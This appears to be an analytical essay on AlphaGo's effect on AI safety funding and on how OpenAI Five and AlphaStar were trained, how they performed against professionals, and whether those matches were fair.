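AI researchers who came to worry about extinction often give reasons other than AlphaGo. *Diary of a Doomer* is by one such researcher, who took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks in late 2012, shortly after Hinton's team had won a major image-recognition competition. In one afternoon the researcher went from thinking that real AI was probably a century away to expecting it in a couple of decades, and decided to join a deep-learning group. At the University of Montreal, colleagues showed little interest in the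 danger until *Superintelligence* came out. An email discussion about FLI's open letter then ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who blamed the public's fears on too much science fiction.

Bengio, who later became one of the best-known people warning about these risks, recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he used to dismiss them because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent. People who thought this way should have been the most likely to change their minds because of AlphaGo, but Bengio only began to campaign on the subject in 2023, after ChatGPT.

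Personal accounts like these probably understate AlphaGo's influence. People tend to credit the book that convinced them AI is dangerous, and may forget the news that made the danger seem close. Early members of a field are also more likely to write memoirs about it, and many early members of AI safety joined before 2016. A student who chose a safety project in 2017 because of the Lee match may never have written about it.

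Tenth-anniversary retrospectives offer little evidence either. Hassabis credits AlphaGo with leading to DeepMind's work on protein structures, mathematics and general AI, and does not mention safety research. That isn't strong evidence that AlphaGo had no effect on safety, because the head of an AI company has obvious reasons to talk about scientific achievements on an anniversary. Lee, quoted in the article, says that AlphaGo gave a preview of the AI era and showed that it was close. That week's news about AI in mathematics prompted Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, to look back at AlphaGo.

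### South Korea and China

AlphaGo's best-documented effect on spending was in South Korea, where the match took place. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye met AI experts and officials and announced a council of about 20 people to make the country's research spending more productive. HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* describes the meeting as hastily arranged. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that the government also promised 1 trillion won, or about $840m, for AI research over five years. That averages $168m a year, about 25 times what the AI safety field spent in 2016.

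According to the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, South Korea's science ministry drew up its AI industry strategy in response to the public attention that followed Lee's defeat. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that the government had given AI little attention before the match, and that investing in it had since become a popular catchphrase among officials.

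The trillion won may not all have been new money, since a five-year programme takes more than two days to plan. Private companies were already setting up the research centre that the government promised to support. During the match, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* predicted that AlphaGo would trigger public investment, but also reported that the government had already taken its first steps. Actual spending may also have been well below the amount promised. A year later, Korea Exposé put the government's investment in public-private AI projects at 20.2 billion won, about a tenth of the promised average of 200 billion a year, although other budgets may have paid for more.

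None of these reports describes the money as AI safety funding. The match had frightened many South Koreans, but their government was more worried about falling behind, which made AlphaGo a reason to build more AI. ETNews cited an official estimate that the country was 2.6 years behind the leaders in AI.

China's response is harder to connect to AlphaGo. In late March 2016, Fortune (2016) carried a report that a Chinese team planned to challenge the program. In May 2017, a newer version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. That July, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Commentators often link the plan to the matches. The link is plausible, but the Lee match would be a likelier cause than the Wuzhen one, because two months is too short to write a national strategy. The plan included some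 provisions on ethics and safety, but its main goals were scientific and industrial leadership.

### How much of the growth was due to AlphaGo?

Spending rose by $3.28m in 2016. AI Impacts attributes the growth mainly to FLI's earlier grants, which led to smaller technical projects, and to more investment by companies, especially DeepMind. AlphaGo cannot have caused the grants, and it had little time to affect other spending that year. DeepMind's new researchers arrived too late in the year to cost much, and money that donors committed after the match would mostly have paid for work in later years. AlphaGo seems unlikely to have caused more than a tenth of the 2016 growth, or about $0.3m.

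AlphaGo had more time to affect spending in 2017, which Farquhar expected to rise by another $3.9m. At his rate of $300,000 per researcher, a DeepMind team of four would cost $1.2m a year. If DeepMind hired all four because of AlphaGo, they would account for about 30% of the expected growth. That estimate is generous, since DeepMind might have built a safety team anyway. Donors also had other reasons to give more that year. According to Timelines Wiki, a number of MIRI's 2017 donations came from people who had made money from cryptocurrency.

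The biggest uncertainty is whether AlphaGo influenced Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI in 2017, which Farquhar's forecast did not include. If AlphaGo made that grant five percentage points more likely, its expected effect would be $1.5m, more than a year's cost of the DeepMind team. Karnofsky's account suggests that AlphaGo made little difference to his thinking, but a small change in the views of such a large donor could outweigh everything else.

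The effect on people is even less certain. The main technical groups outside universities had only about a dozen researchers at the end of 2016, so five students who chose the field because of AlphaGo would have been a significant addition once they graduated. Apart from any such recruits, AlphaGo's direct effect on AI safety in 2016 and 2017 was probably worth a few million dollars at most, and possibly almost nothing. Even if OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no effect, the difference between them and AlphaGo would be fairly small.

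## How did OpenAI Five and AlphaStar work, and how well did they play?

Even though AlphaGo may have done little for AI safety, how big a response the later programs deserved depends partly on what they could do. Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar quite matched AlphaGo, which beat top professionals at the complete game of Go. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions but never learned to play most of the game's heroes. AlphaStar learned the full game of StarCraft II, but its final version was rated no higher than a professional whom an earlier version had beaten 5–0.

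### What OpenAI Five received and controlled

OpenAI Five received the game as numbers rather than screen images. Every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, it got about 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see. Most of them described individual units, with slots for 189 units, including heroes, buildings and the weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. Each slot held facts such as the unit's position, speed, attack strength and recent health. Berner and colleagues chose this format because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision. Drawing every frame of every training game would also have multiplied the computing they needed.

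A neural network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers set by training, turned these observations into actions. About 84% of the parameters belonged to a recurrent layer, which carries numbers forward from each step to the next so that the network's output can depend on earlier observations, such as where an enemy was before it walked out of view. Five identical copies of the network ran in each game, one per hero. They received nearly the same observations, along with a signal for which hero to control, and each kept its own memory.

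For each action, the network picked a type, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. About eight types were available at a typical moment of the games against OG. Depending on the type, the network also picked one of the 189 units as a target, or a spot on a nine-by-nine grid, and a delay of zero to three frames. With at most 30 types, that makes 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. Most of these did nothing at any given moment, because the spell wasn't ready or the target wasn't valid, so the real number of options was between 8,000 and 80,000.

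Hand-written rules controlled which items each hero bought, the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and the movements of the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. The rules were left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. Berner and colleagues think the program would have played better without them, but it reached superhuman level before the team had replaced all the rules. The only data from human games used in the system was statistics on what people buy, which the engineers used to vary the heroes' purchases during training.

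### How OpenAI rewarded it

A program rewarded only for winning gets feedback once every 20,000 or so decisions. Berner and colleagues therefore also rewarded things that Dota players generally agree are good. A win was worth 5 points to every hero on the team, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold, which meant that early in the game 1,000 gold earned a hero more points than a win.

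The engineers subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the two teams could not both gain by leaving each other alone to collect gold. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(t/10), where t is the number of minutes played. After 40 minutes, the multiplier is about 0.13. Without this adjustment, training would have concentrated on the end of the game, when heroes are so powerful that they earn far more reward.

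A setting called "team spirit" controlled how much heroes shared. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero's final reward is

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄,

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 and each of the others receives 0.06. OpenAI started with a low τ, because a hero learns to fight faster when its reward depends on its own actions, and raised it to 1 later in training.

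Rewards like these help only as far as they match what wins games, and OpenAI found a small case where they did not. While fixing a bug, an engineer discovered that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because the change left the rewards roughly the same. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning, the program still learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, though it needed much more play.

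### How the training worked

OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Besides choosing actions, the network estimated how much reward it would collect from the current position onwards. After a stretch of play, the training procedure compared this estimate with what happened. Training made an action more likely in similar positions if play went better than expected after it (a positive "advantage" A), and less likely if play went worse (a negative A).

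PPO limits how far each batch of games can push the network. Let q be the probability that the updated network gives an action, divided by the probability that the network gave it when it played the game. The training procedure maximises the average of

min(qA, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where "clip" means that values of q below 0.8 count as 0.8 and values above 1.2 count as 1.2. If an action had a probability of 10% and turned out well, there is nothing to gain from raising it above 12% on the evidence of that batch. The limit is useful because the recorded games show how the old network's choices worked out, and they become a poor guide once the new network plays very differently.

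The program also has to trade rewards now against rewards later. In most reinforcement learning, a reward that arrives k steps in the future counts for γ^k of its value, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), so the program in effect adds up rewards over about that many steps. Multiplying by T, the length of a step in seconds, gives the planning horizon:

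H = T / (1 − γ).

OpenAI Five's steps lasted 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is 0.133 / 0.0007 = 190 seconds, or about three minutes. (Berner and colleagues give 180 seconds; the difference comes from rounding γ.)

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their value fades quickly. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its value. With a three-minute horizon, a win in the fortieth minute counts for about a thousandth of 1% at the fifth minute, so an early decision could get credit only through the gold and buildings it led to in the meantime. Over the course of training, OpenAI lengthened the horizon to 14 minutes, which raised the figure for the same win to about 8%. When Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled version with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, it won more games than with the three-minute horizon. This is decent evidence that the program learned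 to act for rewards several minutes away, although a later run reached the same strength with a horizon of only six minutes.

### Self-play and surgery

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents were meant to keep it from forgetting how to beat strategies that the current version no longer used. When it beat an old version, the training system chose that version less often, so OpenAI Five spent little time on opponents that were too easy.

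OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that the heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games. Within hours they had learned the basics of collecting gold and fighting over territory, and within days they were using simple human strategies. The one-against-one program had at first beaten other programs but played poorly against people, because it had trained only against itself. OpenAI fixed this by randomly changing the units' health, speed and other properties during training, so that the program had to handle a wider range of situations.

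Random changes also helped OpenAI Five discover things it would otherwise have learned to avoid. Early in training, Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team, killed any hero who attacked it. By the time the heroes were strong enough to win, OpenAI Five would have learned to keep them away. So the engineers varied Roshan's health from game to game, and in some games it was weak enough for beginners to kill.

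OpenAI Five's main training run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. During the run, Valve, which makes Dota 2, kept changing the game's rules, and OpenAI kept adding to what the network received and controlled. Starting again after each change would have taken months, so the engineers used "surgery", which alters a network without changing how it plays. To add a new input, for example, they connected it with weights of zero. The input had no effect at first, and training increased the weights if the information proved useful.

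OpenAI performed this surgery more than twenty times. In August 2018 it enlarged the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million, and in April 2019 it moved the program to a new version of Dota eight days before the match against OG, the world champions. Surgery seems to have weakened the program, though. After the match, OpenAI trained a fresh network under the final settings for two months, using about a fifth as much computing, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI's method could therefore produce a much stronger program than the one that beat OG, but the stronger one never played a comparable match in public.

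### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind presented two quite different versions of AlphaStar in 2019, and reports often treat them as one. The table compares the version DeepMind announced in January with the one described in *Nature* in October. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the October version and is the source of the training details below.

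| | Matches of December 2018 and January 2019 | Version of October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races (the game's three playable sides) | Protoss only | Protoss, Terran and Zerg |
| Maps | One | Four |
| League training | 14 days; 7 for the agent in the live match | 44 days |
| View of the game | All visible units at once; a movable camera in the live match | A movable camera |
| Opponents | The professionals TLO and MaNa | Players on the public European server |
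| Result | Ten wins, then a loss to MaNa | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate humans, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The network learned to predict each action from what the player could see at the time. DeepMind then trained it a little more on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players before it had learned from any games of its own.

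AlphaStar depended on this start far more than OpenAI Five depended on human data. Its basic reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for time, and a program that begins with random play almost never finds a good strategy from such a reward. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues trained an agent without human games, and it ended up weaker than StarCraft II's built-in "very easy" opponent. Both laboratories therefore relied on human knowledge of the game, which OpenAI built into the rewards and DeepMind took from recordings of human games.

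DeepMind also used the recordings to keep AlphaStar's play varied. An agent that is good with ground units will usually lose when it first tries aircraft, because it controls them badly. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore teaches it to give them up. To prevent this, DeepMind drew opening plans at random from human games and gave agents extra reward for following them. It also penalised agents for departing too far from the choices the imitation network would have made.

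### Why self-play can run in circles

DeepMind could not simply let the imitation agent play against itself, because self-play can go in circles. Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors this way mostly plays rock. Its next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the next rock again. Each version beats the one before, so the agent seems to improve, but after three rounds it is back where it began. StarCraft has similar cycles, because a type of army that beats a second type may lose to a third.

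One remedy is to play against a mixture of all earlier versions. An agent that faces rock, paper and scissors equally often can't gain by favouring any one of them. But in StarCraft, most earlier versions are much too weak for the agent to learn anything from them, and DeepMind found that this method did not produce strong agents.

Its solution was league training, a form of self-play in which some agents exist only to expose the weaknesses of others. The league had twelve agents in training at once, four for each race:

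- **Main agents** (one per race) try to beat everyone, and these are the agents that played people.
- **Main exploiters** (one per race) train only to beat the main agents. Once an exploiter beats all three in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, a frozen copy of it joins the league as an opponent and the exploiter starts again from the imitation agent.
- **League exploiters** (two per race) look for strategies that beat the whole league.

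Main agents played 35% of their games against the current main agents, 50% against frozen players from the league's past, and 15% against past exploiters and old opponents they could no longer beat. The system favoured difficult frozen players by giving each a selection weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating that player and p sets how strong the preference is. For example, if p = 2 and the agent beats three frozen players 95%, 70% and 40% of the time, their weights are 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.36. The agent then plays the hardest of them in about 80% of these games and the easiest in fewer than 1%.

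The league grew to almost 900 frozen players in 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues tested its parts separately in smaller experiments, and the results fit the rock-paper-scissors account well. Plain self-play produced agents with nearly the same overall rating as DeepMind's mixture of methods, 1,519 against 1,540. But those agents were much more prone to forgetting how to beat earlier versions. They won an average of 46% of games against whichever earlier version they did worst against, compared with about 70% for the alternatives. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

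In the finished league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so they were improving, at least against opponents that the league had produced. People might still find a strategy that no agent in the league had tried.

### OpenAI Five against professionals

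The table lists OpenAI Five's main matches against strong teams, from Berner and colleagues. Scores give OpenAI Five's wins first.

| Date | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 |
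| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

OpenAI Five's only loss on 5 August came in the third game, when OpenAI let the audience choose the program's heroes and they picked a deliberately bad team. Teams take turns choosing heroes before a game of Dota, and some combinations are much better than others. OpenAI Five had a separate output that estimated its chance of winning, which OpenAI used to choose line-ups. For the audience's team, the estimate before play began was 2.9% (OpenAI, 2018), and the program lost after 36 minutes.

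The defeats at The International two weeks later were more informative. A third party had chosen the line-ups, so neither side had an advantage from picking heroes, and OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI had also just dropped a rule that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier. These couriers had helped the program by constantly bringing healing items, which let its team attack almost without a break. OpenAI had trained the program with the normal single courier for only six days, but did not think this explained the losses.

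OpenAI Five seems to have had a more basic weakness in long games. In its main matches up to that August, it won no game that lasted more than 32 minutes and lost every game that went past 35. Berner and colleagues describe the early program as focusing too much on big group fights and too little on gathering resources for later. It won quickly if the fights went well, but if opponents avoided them, it fell behind and could not recover. Later versions learned to hold back and gather resources when they were losing, and in October the program won two 48-minute games against Team Lithium.

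If OpenAI Five and OG had been equally strong, OpenAI Five would still have had a one in four chance of winning both games. But it had also won ten games in a row in private matches against professional teams since its defeat at The International, which makes luck a much less likely explanation. Against equally strong opponents, the chance of winning all twelve games would be 1 in 4,096. Most of the other teams were weaker than OG, though, so the record is better evidence that the program was stronger than professional teams in general than of how far ahead of the world champions it was.

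### The public Arena

Before the OG match, OpenAI Five's opponents had little chance to practise against it. OpenAI (2019) knew that clever strategies could beat its one-against-one program, and wanted to find out whether they could also beat the full team. From 18 to 21 April 2019, it let anyone play against OpenAI Five online in an event called OpenAI Five Arena.

Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. The program won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and its 42 losses were to 29 different teams. In 3,140 of the wins, the humans left before the end. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. (GamesBeat reported the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, which is for all 7,257 games.) The lower figure probably understates the program's strength slightly, because people mostly left when they were losing, though some left as soon as they saw the line-ups.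 By either figure, the program was far too strong for almost everyone.

The few defeats are better evidence of whether people could learn to beat OpenAI Five. According to GamesBeat, the first came only after 459 games. ONE Esports reports that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won 10 of the 42 games OpenAI Five lost, and three others won three in a row. The team that won ten times had probably discovered something it could repeat. Berner and colleagues give the number of defeats but don't describe the strategies behind them.

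GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. That implies they played about 175 games in total, or six per team, while the average team in the Arena played about two. The 24% overstates how good these teams were, because only teams that had won were counted. But it suggests that persistent opponents could do far better than the overall win rate of 0.6%. Four days of mostly casual play can't show how a top professional team would have done after a month of practice, and OpenAI switched the program off the day after the Arena closed.

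### The heroes it never learned

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and its human opponents had to choose from the same 17. That allows 4,900,896 pairings of two five-hero teams, while the full set allows about 2 × 10^16, over four billion times as many. Professionals spend years learning how to combine and counter heroes, and most of that knowledge didn't apply in these matches.

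The evidence on whether the program could have learned the rest is mixed. Berner and colleagues compared the early stages of training with different numbers of heroes, and found that a pool of 80 slowed learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI tried to expand the program to 25 heroes, it improved too slowly to reach professional level with the new heroes before the OG match. After several weeks, its play with them had reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving. OpenAI did not have time to find out why progress was so slow. The failed expansion deserves more weight than the small experiment, because the experiment covered only the start of training, when the agents still played badly and the differences between heroes mattered less. But the failed expansion doesn't show that the full game was out of reach, since OpenAI could have trained for longer or used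 a larger network.

### AlphaStar against professionals

AlphaStar's first opponent, on 12 December 2018, was TLO. He usually plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race AlphaStar could play at the time. He was still a Grandmaster with Protoss, which put him well above almost all amateurs. A week later AlphaStar played MaNa, a Protoss specialist whom DeepMind ranked among the ten strongest in the world with that race. AlphaStar won both matches 5–0.

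Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that TLO and MaNa played 11 different agents in 11 games, counting the later live match. Each agent had its own preferred style, so a weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might be gone in the next. Lee Sedol, by contrast, faced the same AlphaGo throughout his match, and he won the fourth game after losing the first three. The 10–0 score shows that the agents were very strong against someone meeting them for the first time, but not how they would have done against someone who had studied them.

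MaNa won the eleventh game, which DeepMind streamed live on 24 January 2019. The new agent had to move a camera around the map instead of receiving everything visible at once. It built a large army of Stalkers, a mobile unit, while MaNa scouted carefully and built a force of Immortals, which are good against Stalkers. Korzekwa describes the agent's handling of its units as a blatant failure that MaNa exploited.

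Korzekwa considers three explanations for the defeat: the agent may have struggled with the camera, it had trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, or all the agents may have had flaws that a good player could find within a few games. Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training were mainly responsible, partly because the agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. One game is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right. DeepMind had rated the camera agent almost as highly as the others, at over 7,000 on Blizzard's player scale, but that estimate came from its internal league, and the defeat is a reason to be wary of ratings that agents earn mostly by playing each other.

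### AlphaStar on the public ladder

DeepMind gave the October version a much better test by entering it on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official server, which matches players of similar strength and updates their ratings after every game. Players could choose whether to take part, and most did. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so its opponents did not know when they were playing it, and it received no information about who they were.

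AlphaStar's final agents played 30 games with each race. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all at Grandmaster level and above 99.8% of ranked players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of the about 90,000 players ranked on the European server, which would leave roughly 135 people ahead of it.

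To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues calculated TLO's rating from his 200 most recent games and got 6,334, close to the 6,336 that Battle.net reported. In Battle.net's model, a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability Φ(d/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By that formula, AlphaStar would beat TLO in about 46% of games when playing Protoss, 31% with Terran and 19% with Zerg.

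These percentages are rough. A rating based on thirty games has a standard error of about 130 points, so the Protoss agent and TLO were too close to tell which was stronger. But TLO was not among the very best players in the world, and nothing in the ladder results suggests that AlphaStar would have beaten those who were. The paper reports no match between the October version and a leading professional. The agent may still have been improving, since 17 more days of training had taken it from the top 0.5% of players to the top 0.15%.

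Anonymity made the rating more trustworthy because people couldn't change how they played in response to knowing they faced a machine. But it also kept them from studying AlphaStar and preparing a strategy against it, as professionals do before a tournament, so the test did not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up under repeated play, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. They had to halt an earlier round of testing after 50 games because players had worked out which account was AlphaStar's. MaNa, who found the October version's games compelling, said that as a professional he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

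## Were the matches fair to the human players?

When DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa in January 2019, it argued that the program had won through better strategy and better handling of its units, not through its click rate, reaction time or view of the map. StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), which counts every command, useful or not. By DeepMind's count, AlphaStar averaged about 280 APM, while MaNa averaged 390 and TLO 678. AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed, whereas people typically react to a simple signal in about 250.

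Many players disagreed, mainly because an average doesn't show short bursts of speed. A player who gives 100 commands a minute for nine minutes and 1,000 in the tenth averages only 190. But if the deciding battle happens in the tenth minute, the opponent faces 1,000 commands a minute.

Human averages also include many commands that do nothing. Professionals click repeatedly on the same spot or flick between groups of units to keep their hands moving. Korzekwa tried this in two games against StarCraft II's built-in opponent, and needless clicking raised the average from 50 APM to 130 with little effect on the game. Holding down a key can inflate the count even more, because a computer can be set to repeat the command over 100 times a second, or over 6,000 APM.

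Effective APM is meant to correct for this by leaving out repeated and pointless commands. On 29 January, five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified in its article that TLO's APM was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's effective APM sometimes rose above both players' in bursts. DeepMind accepted the critics' main factual point but did not change its conclusion that AlphaStar won by making better decisions.

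Bursts matter because a few seconds of fighting can decide a StarCraft game. A player with the smaller army can still win a battle by pulling each damaged unit back just before it dies, so that the enemy wastes time finding a new target. To save each unit, the player must select it, give it an order and click accurately, and a large battle may require dozens of these rescues. *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* (Young, 2019) drew on a critique by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who thought AlphaStar could act two or three times as fast in a fight as Serral, the fastest professional. By this account, AlphaStar could attack uphill through a narrow passage with a badly chosen army and still win.

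### What the replays showed

StarCraft II saves each game as a replay, which is a list of the commands both players gave. Korzekwa used replays to measure how fast professionals play in battle. He asked StarCraft fans on Reddit to name exceptionally fast players, collected 51 tournament replays that included them, and analysed 15. He also analysed MaNa's five games against AlphaStar from December 2018. For each player he took the highest peaks in APM, averaged over five seconds, and watched the game to check whether the player was mainly fighting then. He then added a few more five-second stretches from battles.

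The second game between AlphaStar and MaNa shows why this was necessary. On the raw numbers MaNa was faster, with an average of 270 APM to AlphaStar's 180 and a peak of 615 to AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached his peak early on, while he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either of them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. It was picking off MaNa's most vulnerable units, lifting others off the ground so that they couldn't fight, and steering its own army away from dangerous spots. (Korzekwa's averages for this game are about a third lower than DeepMind's for the matches as a whole. Part of the gap may come from how each counted actions, so figures from the two sources are not strictly comparable.)

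In the 15 games between humans, professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) outside combat, but in combat they usually peaked at about 200 to 350. A few combat peaks were higher, but those players were also clicking needlessly or ordering new units, and Korzekwa could not say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on fighting alone. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM in combat for five seconds on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. At 500 APM it gave about 42 useful commands in five seconds, while a professional at 350 gives about 29, some of which do nothing.

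Korzekwa also looked at how fast a player needed to be to win. One professional won a tournament game with a combat peak of only 215 APM. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every win over MaNa, so those games don't show that it could beat him at the speed people need to beat each other.

The exact figures are uncertain. Korzekwa is not an expert player and judged by eye whether someone was mainly fighting. The software he used could misplace events by a few seconds, which is a large error when each measurement covers only five seconds. He relied on tips from fans, so he may have missed faster players. These problems could easily move the human range up or down, but it would have to move a long way to include AlphaStar's bursts. Pietikäinen's "two or three times as fast" seems too high for a comparison with the fastest professionals, at least over five seconds, but AlphaStar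 was about twice as fast as some ordinary professionals.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but speed can't be the whole explanation, because older StarCraft programs were far faster and none had come close to professional level. DeepMind noted that many of them kept up thousands or even tens of thousands of APM. To benefit from its bursts of speed, AlphaStar first had to build an economy and an army that could stand up to one of the best Protoss players in the world. Its decisions were good enough to get it into battles it had a chance of winning, and its speed then probably won many of them. Five games are too few to tell how often it would have won without the extra speed.

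In early 2019 Korzekwa had also surveyed friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group on Facebook. The 20 people who gave usable answers generally thought the matches had unfairly favoured AlphaStar. Of 12 possible reasons for its win over MaNa, they rated its peak APM and its control of the camera highest. They agreed unanimously that its handling of units in combat had been important. The respondents rated their own knowledge of StarCraft at 4.6 out of 10 on average, so their answers are evidence of what an interested audience believed but not of why AlphaStar won.

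### Seeing the whole map

A StarCraft player's screen shows only a small part of the map, and the player moves a camera to look elsewhere. In its ten wins, AlphaStar used a raw interface that listed all visible units on the map and their properties. Enemy units that its own units could not see remained hidden. But AlphaStar never had to use an action to look around or to select a unit to check its health, and it could direct fights on opposite sides of the map at the same time. It also gave orders by specifying a unit and a location, so it could not misclick.

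DeepMind replied that, by its calculation, AlphaStar switched its attention between parts of the game about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals. But this figure describes where AlphaStar acted, not what it knew, and a player who acts in one place at a time still gains a lot from learning immediately when something happens elsewhere. DeepMind also pointed to the version with a camera, which had nearly the same rating, but this was an internal rating that MaNa's win over the camera version had put in doubt.

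### The limits in the October version

DeepMind dealt with both complaints in the version of AlphaStar that played on the public ladder. This version had to use a camera, and DeepMind worked with TLO to set a stricter limit on its speed. DeepMind allowed it at most 22 "agent actions" in any five seconds. One agent action can select a unit, choose what it should do and pick a target, and the game's own counter records this as up to three actions. The limit works out as follows:

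- 22 agent actions in 5 seconds is 22 × 12 = 264 a minute.
- At up to three counted actions each, that is 264 × 3 = 792 APM.

This is a generous limit. A professional who peaks at 350 APM in combat and needs three actions for a complete order gives about 117 orders a minute, less than half of what AlphaStar could give. This slightly understates what people can do, because they can select a group once and then give it several orders. AlphaStar also used up an agent action each time it moved the camera, which added nothing to its APM. If it moved the camera 30 times a minute, its maximum would fall to 234 × 3 = 702 APM.

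AlphaStar seems to have stayed well below the limit. Before DeepMind published these details, players had posted dozens of replays of games against accounts they suspected were AlphaStar. In the replays Korzekwa looked at, the highest peak was 380 APM, and it occurred outside combat. DeepMind also had a reason to slow the program down, because it didn't want opponents to know they were playing a machine, and bursts like those against MaNa would have revealed this.

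The suspected accounts also made mistakes that strong human players almost never make. They trapped their own units inside their base with buildings, crowded units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single enemy, and kept following plans that were not working. Programs for much older games had similar weaknesses. In the earlier matches, AlphaStar's speed may have helped it get away with such mistakes.

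The professionals DeepMind quoted were satisfied with the new limits. TLO said the program's control was excellent but within what a person could in theory achieve, and that playing it felt very fair. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer compared its reflexes and speed to those of the best professionals. MaNa thought the limits made for compelling games. These opinions are some evidence that the matches were fair, because top players know what human control looks like, but they are not independent. TLO had helped set the limits. DeepMind lists him as a member of the AlphaStar team and thanks the other two for advice.

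After October, the complaints about the whole-map view and the extreme bursts no longer applied, but the complaint about accuracy still did, because AlphaStar still received lists of units instead of a picture and gave orders without a mouse. A person making 300 accurate clicks a minute has a much harder task than a program that outputs 300 locations.

### Reflexes and rules in Dota 2

OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions a second for each hero, or 450 a minute. This number isn't comparable with actions per minute in StarCraft, because many of the decisions must have continued what the hero was already doing. Speed also matters less in Dota, where a player usually controls one hero rather than an army.

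Players complained more about reflexes. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, only one frame of the game faster than the 250 typical of people. But the human figure is for responding to a single expected signal. In a Dota fight, a player also has to notice which of five enemies is acting, recognise the spell and move the mouse to the right place, while OpenAI Five received the information about enemies and spells as numbers.

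*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes several of the resulting complaints. The AI researcher Mike Cook noticed that OpenAI Five interrupted enemy spells and combined its heroes' strongest abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, even though its reaction time was close to human. A reader of Young's column suggested a more ordinary explanation for one of these interruptions. The program had already seen the enemy hero coming, and a person watching that hero with a finger on the right key might have done the same. But unlike OpenAI Five, that person would have had to pay less attention to the other four enemies.

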